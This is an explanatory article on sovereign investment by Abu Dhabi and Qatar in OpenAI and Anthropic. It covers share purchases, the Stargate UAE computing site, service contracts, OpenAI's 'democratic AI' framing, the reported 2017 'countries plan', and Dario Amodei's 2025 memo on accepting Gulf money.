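# Gulf sovereign investment in OpenAI and Anthropic

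## The companies, the Gulf funds and what passes between them

Investors owned or controlled by the governments of Abu Dhabi and Qatar began buying shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two American artificial-intelligence companies, in March 2024. Since then Abu Dhabi has also become the site of a large OpenAI computing project and a customer for OpenAI's models, so the same few state bodies now deal with OpenAI in several roles.

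Gulf investment in OpenAI and Anthropic divides opinion because of what the two companies have said about themselves. Both say they exist to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. OpenAI has written that it wants to "make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI". Anthropic first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national-security grounds but later changed course, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The investors answer to hereditary rulers, and critics object to the Gulf states' human-rights records.

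### The two companies and their need for capital

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for larger research and wider deployment, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls that arm, which since October 2025 has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profit. The need for money drove much of this restructuring. In late 2024, OpenAI explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares.

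Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters.

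Both companies are frontier labs, which train models that rank among the most capable in the world. Training takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity on which models run. A lab pays for compute before it has a model to sell, and pays again each time a customer uses the model. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity and earned $4.6 billion in revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But in the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

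The larger demand for capital comes from the need to book chips and data centres years ahead. Since the end of 2025 Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure under agreements that run for between one and 20 years, and it owes many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei has said the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold. Investors' money helps protect it against such a shortfall. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so most of what it had raised was backing its contracts and had not yet been spent on chips.

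OpenAI describes the same dependence as a loop in which more compute yields better models, better models bring in more revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round in March, when its revenue was $2 billion a month, so the round equaled about five years of sales at that pace.

### The investors and who controls them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf monarchies, members or appointees of the ruling family oversee these funds. Most of the Gulf sovereign investment in OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Abu Dhabi, the capital and richest member of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), through three closely linked bodies.

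Mubadala is Abu Dhabi's second-largest sovereign wealth fund. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), published in the political-economy magazine Phenomenal World, describes G42 as the holding company through which the emirate runs most of its AI ventures. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 launched MGX, an investment company for AI and its infrastructure. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a member of the ruling family and the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX, which holds the shares.

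MGX invests outside money as well as Abu Dhabi's own. Gulf News reports that MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target, and The National reports that the commitments came from investors around the world. MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. It owns shares in three direct rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so its bet on the industry does not depend on any one of them winning. Elon Musk founded xAI, which has since merged with his rocket company SpaceX.

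G42 had to cut its ties to China before American companies could work closely with it. During the Biden administration, it was using chips from the Chinese firm Huawei and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. It removed the chips and gave up the stakes after secret negotiations with the US Commerce Department. Phenomenal World calls the break with China partial because G42's holding in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon.

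Qatar invests through its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which had about $524 billion in September 2025. QIA has bought into Anthropic more than once, most recently in the round reported in Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It also holds shares in xAI. The Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another state investor, is also among Anthropic's major backers.

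Semafor's June 2026 list of Gulf holdings in the leading labs included no Saudi stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) instead backs HUMAIN, a national AI company launched in 2025 to run data centres inside the kingdom, and HUMAIN has invested in xAI. Some Saudi money may still reach OpenAI indirectly. Sanabil, a PIF subsidiary, has backed the venture-capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue and Insight Partners, which all took part in OpenAI's March 2026 round. It is not clear whether Sanabil's money was in the particular funds that bought the shares.

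### What the states want

The most obvious motive for investing is profit. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and at that price MGX had an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion, a spokesperson told The National. The shares fell about 8.5% during trading the next day.

These governments also want an income that will outlast oil. For two decades they invested in American technology companies but, according to Phenomenal World, got few technology transfers and few new industries at home in return. Domestic data centres could let them use cheap electricity to produce computing power they can sell. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI capacity running by 2034, which he expects to handle 6 to 7 percent of the world's AI workload. Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion to put AI into its administration by the end of 2027.

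The Gulf states' AI plans depend on advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs the best of them, and US export controls require a licence to sell them to certain countries, so the plans also depend on each state's standing in Washington. Successive administrations have encouraged ties between Gulf states and American technology companies. In June 2023 the Biden White House arranged meetings between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later Donald Trump withdrew his predecessor's detailed chip rules on the day he landed in Riyadh, and agreements to supply chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE were reached during the same trip.

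Phenomenal World, which is sharply critical of American policy in the region, reads these events as a trade of capital for chips, helped by personal ties. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families, shortly before Trump's inauguration. The timing of the large investment pledges fits that reading reasonably well, but it is much weaker evidence that buying shares in a particular lab earned anyone a licence.

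### Four kinds of dealing

Talk of "Gulf money in AI" tends to run together four relationships in which quite different things change hands.

When a fund buys new shares, the lab gets cash that it never has to repay and the state gets a claim on the lab's future value. The lab gets no money if the fund buys from an existing shareholder. Mubadala entered Anthropic in March 2024 by buying shares from the bankrupt estate of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, so the payment went to the estate and Anthropic received no new capital. The total size of a funding round can also exaggerate a fund's role in it. OpenAI named MGX among the co-leaders of its $122 billion round, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reports that MGX was one of five firms co-leading a final portion of about $10 billion.

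When the state finances data centres in the United States, its money goes into buildings and equipment. MGX joined Nvidia, Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and xAI to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion, and the partners have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. The state gets a share in a business that earns rent from computing, and it is seen to contribute to American industry. A lab can rent capacity without raising the money to build it. Such a purchase doesn't give MGX shares in the labs that might become tenants or place any chips in the Gulf.

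Abu Dhabi will also host computing capacity for OpenAI. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt computing site there that G42 is building and that OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. Reuters describes it as the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). Abu Dhabi gains the physical presence of advanced chips, which owning shares would not bring it, and OpenAI gains electricity and computing capacity. In *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, says the first talks with UAE officials took place in 2023 and centred on whether there would be enough chips and power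 to meet demand. Because the chips leave the United States, the project needs American export licences.

The last relationship is that of supplier and customer. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes along with their first use:

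- The Abu Dhabi government is converting regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits. A pilot is already running on food imports, and officials keep the final decision.
- Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments and assess risk.
- The state oil company, ADNOC, will run OpenAI's models on infrastructure inside the UAE.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

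The state gets working tools, and OpenAI gets customers and a local distributor. According to Infobae, the official statement did not include the value of any of the contracts, so their share of OpenAI's revenue is unknown.

The four relationships are distinct, but the parties to them overlap. Mubadala is a customer of OpenAI and a founder of MGX, an OpenAI shareholder. G42, the other founder of MGX, also builds the Abu Dhabi site and distributes the models. While Altman was signing service contracts, OpenAI was seeking commitments from MGX and other investors for a round that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that the round could raise $20 billion to $30 billion and that regional funds were discussing taking part.

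Anthropic's deals in the table below are all purchases of its shares. The last came with its stock-market listing. The listing and a private placement together raised $107.3 billion, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. MGX already owned Anthropic shares before its first purchase in the table. Amounts are for the whole round or transaction, not just the Gulf investor's part.

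| Date | Gulf party | Deal | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala | Buys the bulk of the Anthropic shares that FTX's estate sells for $884 million | Shares, from an existing holder | Phenomenal World |
| October 2024 | MGX | Joins OpenAI's $6.6 billion round | Shares | Phenomenal World |
| May 2025 | UAE | Agrees with the United States on a path to buying advanced Nvidia chips | Gulf hosting | Phenomenal World |
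| September 2025 | QIA | Joins Anthropic's $13 billion round | Shares | Phenomenal World |
| November 2025 | G42 | Receives US clearance to buy chips for Stargate UAE | Gulf hosting | Phenomenal World |
| February 2026 | MGX | Co-leads Anthropic's $30 billion round, at a valuation of $380 billion | Shares | Gulf News |
| March 2026 | MGX | Co-leads the last part of OpenAI's $122 billion round, at a valuation of $852 billion | Shares | OpenAI, Bloomberg |
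| May 2026 | MGX, QIA | Join Anthropic's $65 billion round, at a valuation of $965 billion | Shares | Semafor, Zawya |
| By November 2026 | MGX | Completes the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers with its partners | US data centres | Phenomenal World, Gulf News |
| 2 November 2026 | Abu Dhabi government, Mubadala, ADNOC, G42 | Sign four agreements to use or distribute OpenAI's models | AI services | Stanciuc, Infobae |
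| November 2026 | MGX | Buys more shares in Anthropic's stock-market listing, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion | Shares | The National, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz |

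## OpenAI's case for building with the Gulf

OpenAI's dealings with Abu Dhabi began with a worry about chips and electricity. Solaimani, its regional policy lead, told WAM that the 2023 talks also covered which countries had the vision and means to use AI to benefit their people. OpenAI's public case is still that it needs resources the Gulf can supply, and it also presents building there as a way to spread AI with democratic roots.

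### From chip factories to Stargate

In 2023 and early 2024, Altman sought backers for a network of AI chip factories. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he was talking to investors including the UAE government, and that the plan could require as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion. No venture of that size followed, but the later deals followed the same reasoning that a lab expecting to run short of compute should go to whoever can pay for more.

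MGX became an OpenAI shareholder in October 2024, when it joined the $6.6 billion round. Three months later it joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend as much as $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, according to *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*, a Gulf News article that celebrates the region's role. The $500 billion is the target for the whole venture, and MGX's contribution can't be inferred from it.

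The Abu Dhabi site came next. In mid-May 2025 the two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt campus there, at an unveiling attended by Trump and the UAE's president. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. A week after the unveiling, the companies launched Stargate UAE, which is to occupy one gigawatt of the campus.

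### The terms of Stargate UAE

*Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the launch announcement on the website of the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, confirms that G42 will build Stargate UAE and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia will supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco will supply networking and security. SoftBank is a partner with no stated task.

The announcement doesn't name an owner. This matters because the owner keeps the buildings, and perhaps the chips inside them, after the builder finishes and even if the operator's contract ends. The announcement also gives no price, but the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of the one-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion.

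The partners promoted the site partly for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests), which is faster when the servers are nearby. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* estimated that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. It also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but did not explain the phrase. So OpenAI was planning a regional hub with the Emirati state as its host and one of its customers.

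OpenAI described the deal as "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and the other in Stargate's American data centres. The Emirati investment in the American data centres would be on top of what the UAE had already pledged to invest in the United States, and it lets OpenAI present a foreign site as a gain for American infrastructure. Neither OpenAI nor the Emirati announcement gave a sum or schedule for the American investment, so outsiders can't check whether the two investments match.

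### How far construction has got

Construction began in 2025. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster, were still due to come online that year. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this first part as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company as saying that work "never stopped" during the war with Iran. In November, the week of Anthropic's listing, Gulf News still described the site as under construction.

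The other four gigawatts are much less certain. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan after Iranian attacks in the region, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". These accounts are compatible, because the people who described the redesign also expected the first phase to continue with added protection. OpenAI's own cluster therefore looks fairly secure, but the five-gigawatt figure often cited alongside it is an aspiration. Power could also be an obstacle. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the campus at full capacity could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

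OpenAI already runs models in the UAE. The permit-checking pilot uses chips in Emirati data centres through what Stanciuc calls OpenAI's local inference service.

### Raising money in 2026

Altman returned to the region at the start of 2026 and met investors, including some of Abu Dhabi's leading state-backed funds, to arrange a round of $50 billion or more at a valuation of about $750 billion to $830 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). By the end of March the round had reached $122 billion. MGX co-led the final portion, which was about $10 billion. Even if it had bought all of that portion, it would have supplied only about 8% of the total.

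The autumn round was harder to raise. OpenAI sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled back as investors cooled on AI companies. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was talking to several Emirati funds about helping to anchor the round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. On 6 November a source said that OpenAI had closed an initial $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and two investors told Reuters that SoftBank and MGX had taken part, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, described the Emirati participants as a syndicate and said the round might reach $20 billion. American investors, including Coatue, T. Rowe Price and Sequoia, also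 took part.

The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* relays a CNBC report that the Emirati investment might come with an agreement to supply OpenAI with more computing capacity from the UAE. The terms were still under negotiation, and NDTV's report on the first closing doesn't mention a computing deal. If the two sides did agree to one, the same negotiation would settle who owns part of OpenAI and where some of its models run. OpenAI could fairly call that efficient, since it needs both money and compute, but combining the deals would also make it harder to treat the shareholding as purely financial.

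Altman signed the 2 November agreements between those talks and the closing, during the week of ADIPEC, a major oil and gas conference in the UAE. He used the visit to argue that energy is one of OpenAI's main constraints. Infobae reported that he told the audience the physical world that supplies AI will be the dominant factor in its cost. ADNOC expects OpenAI's agents to continuously forecast crude oil supply, demand, prices and margins, according to The Business Times.

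Abu Dhabi described its plan to make regulations machine-readable as a step towards the world's first "AI-native" government. But the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* points out that there is only one pilot so far, with no word on how many services will follow. No public evidence shows that the service contracts were a condition of investment, or vice versa, though the timing of the signings invites that suspicion. Talks on both had been under way for some time.

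### What "democratic" means when the partner is a monarchy

Stargate UAE was the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build "sovereign" AI, meaning AI capacity that a state can run on its own territory. OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government and describes it as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The company aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase, as the foundation for what it called a "democratically powered AI network".

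Ten months earlier, Altman had used the word more strictly in *Who will control the future of AI?*, an opinion article published in the Washington Post in July 2024. He described one future in which the United States and allied nations lead and spread the technology's benefits widely, and another in which authoritarian governments lead and use AI to strengthen their hold on power. He wrote that there was no third option and called for a US-led coalition to bring about the first.

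The UAE fits badly into that scheme. It is a close American partner, which puts it in the first camp, but its rulers inherit their positions, and the article warned about that kind of government. Altman's statement at the launch of Stargate UAE avoided the problem by leaving out the word "democratic". He spoke instead of working with "allies and partners" and of letting breakthroughs "emerge from more places". The company's announcement did use the word, which raises the question of what it could mean there.

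The word "democratic" can't describe the UAE's political system. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, is the president's brother, and Emirati voters did not elect either man.

"Democratic" could describe where the technology comes from. An American company supplies the models, and elected governments in Washington set the terms for exporting the chips. This reading fits the announcement best, since OpenAI repeatedly mentions coordination with the US government. But then "democratic" means little more than "American". It would describe who controls the supply, but not whether people in the UAE have any say in how their state uses what it buys.

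OpenAI's staff also argue from access. Solaimani told WAM that the company's mission is to "put AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Wide access could matter a lot in a country with a restricted press, provided ChatGPT answers questions there as freely as it does elsewhere. But a state can give everyone a useful tool without giving up any power, as governments of every kind have done with electricity and telephones.

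OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI is the most demanding. When it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, the company gave examples of what it meant: people are free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. A monarchy could in principle meet this standard, because it concerns what a government does with AI, not how the government came to power. Outsiders could also test whether the standard is met if they knew the contract terms.

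The Stargate UAE announcement lists the fields in which the country will use OpenAI's tools, including government, energy, healthcare and education, but no uses that the state has agreed to forgo. OpenAI's general rules for customers presumably apply there too, though they would be harder to enforce against the state that hosts the servers than against an ordinary client.

In the food-import pilot, officials keep the final decision and can trace each assessment to the regulation behind it. These safeguards are sensible in any country, and they let officials catch errors in how the system interprets a rule. But they would not help an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unjust, because the project takes the government's regulations as given. The five-year agreement with Inception42 covers government bodies generally, so the pilot shows only how the most harmless use works.

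### The argument that refusal hands the Gulf to China

Defenders of these deals often argue that if American companies turn a Gulf state away, it will buy from China. In its Stargate UAE announcement, OpenAI wrote about helping "allies gain access to transformative AI responsibly and securely" and did not mention China. But the defenders' argument follows easily from Altman's 2024 article, because if only two camps can lead in AI, a customer refused by one will go to the other.

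The argument is that the UAE has the money and the will to build AI whatever anyone else decides. It cannot make the most advanced chips or models by itself, and only the United States and China can supply them at scale. Once a government has built its offices, companies and schools around one country's systems, switching is expensive, so the first supplier stays in place for years. An American company can set conditions on security and use only if it is the supplier. On this reasoning, if American companies refused, the Gulf would have just as much AI and the United States would have less say over it.

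Evidence supports parts of this. G42 had used Huawei chips, so it had a Chinese supplier to turn to. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. American negotiators could not have obtained that promise without something to offer.

The same history also weakens the threat. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia's, which suggests that it thought the American chips were much better. A buyer with such a strong preference is less able to walk away than the argument assumes, and Washington could perhaps have asked for more. The UAE's promise also came out of negotiations between governments. OpenAI's presence made the American offer more attractive, but if OpenAI alone had stayed out, the US government could still have offered the chips, and another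 American lab might have offered the models. The argument is therefore much weaker as a justification for one company's decision than as a case against refusal by the whole United States.

The argument that Gulf states could otherwise buy from China also has no obvious limit, because any government with that option could use it to demand American technology, however it treats its people. OpenAI seems to answer that it works with "allies" and in coordination with the US government. That leaves whichever administration is in office to judge which governments are acceptable. This is a large decision to hand over for a company that includes democratic values in its programme's description, though one can also argue that elected officials should make it rather than a private company.

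OpenAI has cited China when seeking money before. From 2017, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Asked for his source, he reportedly replied that he had "heard things". An unnamed official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. This is only one official's view of a claim made years before the Gulf deals, and Chinese competition in AI has since become clear. But the episode is still a reason to want evidence when a company cites China while raising money.

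### The "countries plan"

The same New Yorker investigation described an early idea that staff called the "countries plan" (Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, April 2026). Farrow and Marantz reported that in 2017 Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an international arms race in AI, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed instead that the company could make money by getting rival states, including China and Russia, to compete for its technology, possibly in a bidding war.

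Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the idea "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party protects itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, every government might prefer that nobody paid for a race, but none could risk being the one that had not paid. Clark added that the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Hedley recalled the premise more bluntly, as a question about selling Vladimir Putin the most destructive technology ever invented, and said his colleagues did not dispute that description.

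OpenAI called this account of the talks "ridiculous" and said that nobody had taken such a plan seriously. It said that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks that might encourage nations to cooperate. The New Yorker, which said it had reviewed documents from the time, reported that the plan was real and popular with executives.

According to the New Yorker, staff objections ended the plan. A junior researcher remembered thinking in a meeting that the idea was "completely fucking insane". PC Gamer reports that the leadership dropped the plan some months later, after employees had talked about quitting, and Futurism writes that some threatened to quit. Hedley believed that Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers, though Altman may well remember it differently.

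Both sides agree that OpenAI's leaders discussed how governments might relate to the company and one another. They disagree about whether the aim was cooperation or a bidding war, and about how far the idea got. The documents would probably settle much of this, but the public has only the New Yorker's description of them. The named critics have left OpenAI, and Clark later took a senior post at Anthropic, its main rival, which gives him an interest in how the story sounds. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi judged the New Yorker article mostly fair but thought it tended to present events in a suspicious light.

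Some commentators connect the plan with the Gulf. When the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed the two reporters on *Lawfare Daily*, they discussed the plan and Altman's ties to the region together, as national-security concerns (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). OpenAI for Countries resembles the plan in that it also offers governments a technology they are afraid to be without, and the UAE is now both a customer and a source of capital.

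But the Abu Dhabi deals differ greatly from the 2017 idea, which, as reported, would have treated China and Russia as bidders like any others. The Abu Dhabi deals have Washington's approval, and the UAE had to give up Chinese ties to get them. No one has reported that OpenAI used a rival government's offer to push Abu Dhabi into investing, and MGX has had a clear commercial reason to invest, since OpenAI's valuation has risen with almost every round.

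## Anthropic's case for taking the money

Abu Dhabi's state investors first bought Anthropic shares in March 2024, seven months before MGX joined an OpenAI funding round. Anthropic did not initiate the sale of its shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, first gave a reason for seeking such money more than a year later, in an internal message to staff.

### The sale of FTX's shares

FTX had paid $500 million for its stake in Anthropic in 2021. After the exchange collapsed, its bankruptcy estate had to sell its assets to repay customers and other creditors. In February 2024 a US judge allowed the estate to sell the shares, which court documents listed as 7.84% of the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. By then they were worth more than $1 billion.

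Most of what is known about Anthropic's view of the buyers comes from a CNBC report that relied on unnamed sources. According to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site that relayed the report, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, and one source said its executives cited national security. Mubadala was among the other sovereign funds under consideration. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* adds that Anthropic's founders had the right to reject a buyer but took no part in the sale process.

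The estate then sold two-thirds of its stake to about two dozen investors for roughly $880 million. More than half of that money came from the Abu Dhabi government through ATIC Third International Investment Company, the state company through which Mubadala invested. ATIC paid $500 million for 16.7 million shares, or about $30 each, DatacenterDynamics reported. The next biggest buyer, the trading firm Jane Street, spent almost $100 million.

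That money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic did not have the usual reason for accepting an awkward investor, which is to raise cash for research or chips.

It is unclear what rule Anthropic was following. A rule against taking money from authoritarian governments would have allowed the Mubadala purchase, because the money went to creditors and not to Anthropic. But it would also have allowed a Saudi purchase, which Anthropic reportedly refused. So the company must have cared who held its shares, yet a ban on authoritarian shareholders would have excluded Abu Dhabi too.

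A case-by-case judgment about security fits the facts better. Anthropic may have thought an Abu Dhabi fund safer than a Saudi one, though CNBC's sources, as reported, gave no reason for the difference. The worry that technology might leak to China applied at least as much to Abu Dhabi, given G42's Chinese ties. Anthropic may also have hesitated to use its veto widely. Rejecting every sovereign fund would have excluded the estate's largest buyer, and FTX's customers would have borne the loss.

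Semafor and others have since described an early Anthropic policy against taking any Gulf money. The events of March 2024 support a narrower account, in which Anthropic refused Saudi money but let an Abu Dhabi fund become a shareholder. If Anthropic never had a general ban, its reversal in 2025 was smaller, from tolerating a Gulf shareholder to seeking more.

### What Amodei had said about democracies and AI

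Amodei's public statements were more about power than money. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about how well AI could turn out, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. If anything, he expected it to improve surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats already use. He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies therefore had to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Otherwise, he argued, authoritarian states might overpower them, and nobody would be able to prevent human-rights abuses inside those states.

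Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the bargain than competing.

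Three months later, Amodei applied the same thinking to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that export controls mattered more than ever because they kept democratic nations at the forefront. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just come close to the performance of American models at lower cost, which some people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei also estimated that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, which gives some idea of the sums he had in mind when he later wrote about capital.

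In a footnote to that essay, Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny China "or any other authoritarian country" the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. His aim was to stop such countries from gaining military dominance.

The arguments Amodei had published concern who controls the chips, the models and the military power that might come from them, and do not set a rule about shareholders. A fund with a small stake in a lab controls none of the three, so a Gulf investment in Anthropic does not plainly contradict those arguments.

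But it fits his strategy poorly. In the entente, countries outside the coalition get the benefits of AI in return for supporting the coalition's political aims, but a state can buy shares, and with them a claim on AI's profits, without promising anything about democracy. The footnote doesn't cover this either, because a rising share price helps whoever controls the fund rather than the country's patients, as a new medicine would.

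The 2024 essay also included an appeal that reads differently after the memo. Amodei wrote that nothing guaranteed AI would favour democracy, so it was up to "us as individual actors" to push it that way. He expected this to require "great sacrifice and commitment".

### The July 2025 memo

Anthropic was a much smaller company in 2025 than it is now. In March it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. In May, Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accompanied Trump on his tour of the Middle East, but no one from Anthropic did. In July Amodei told his staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and other outlets reported on it in the following days.

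Three of those accounts quote enough to rebuild the argument: The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, a report in The American Bazaar, and one by Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Anthropic should stay at the frontier of AI. Amodei assumed this ("If we want to stay on the frontier") and did not defend it in the quoted passages.
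2. The Middle East has a "truly giant amount of capital", which he put at "easily $100B or more".
3. Access to this capital would help Anthropic greatly. Without it, staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder".
4. Rivals were already gaining an advantage from ever closer ties to the region. Anthropic had failed to prevent this across the industry, and as a single company it was now "stuck with it".
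5. Taking the money would "enrich dictators". This was a real cost, but a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person may ever benefit from its success.
6. Authoritarian governments could use AI itself to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.
7. An investment that is purely financial does not give them that power, provided that Anthropic builds no data centres in the region and enforces its usage policies.

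Anthropic should therefore seek a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries". It should find out how much it could raise without agreeing to anything further, and "hold firm" if investors ask for more.

The link between the military danger and the refusal to build data centres is partly an inference, because The American Bazaar reports both points but doesn't quote a sentence that joins them. Amodei publicly supplied the missing step six months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on its publication day, 26 January. He warned that a non-democratic government could seize large data centres on its territory and use the AI running there for its own ends. A shareholder has nothing comparable to seize, and the worst a passive investor can do with its shares is make money from them and spend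 it badly.

Even so, he ranked this danger below the threat from China and below democracies' own abuse of AI. In a footnote, he conceded that large data centres in such countries might help democracies compete with China, especially if companies from democracies controlled them, and that they posed little risk unless they were very large. He advised caution, a softer position than the flat refusal outlets had reported from the memo.

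Amodei himself raised the memo's weakest point, which is the "implicit promise of investing in future rounds". A company that is counting on an investor investing again has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody has asked for anything. Amodei called this "soft power". He also feared that the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to some of the things it wanted to refuse.

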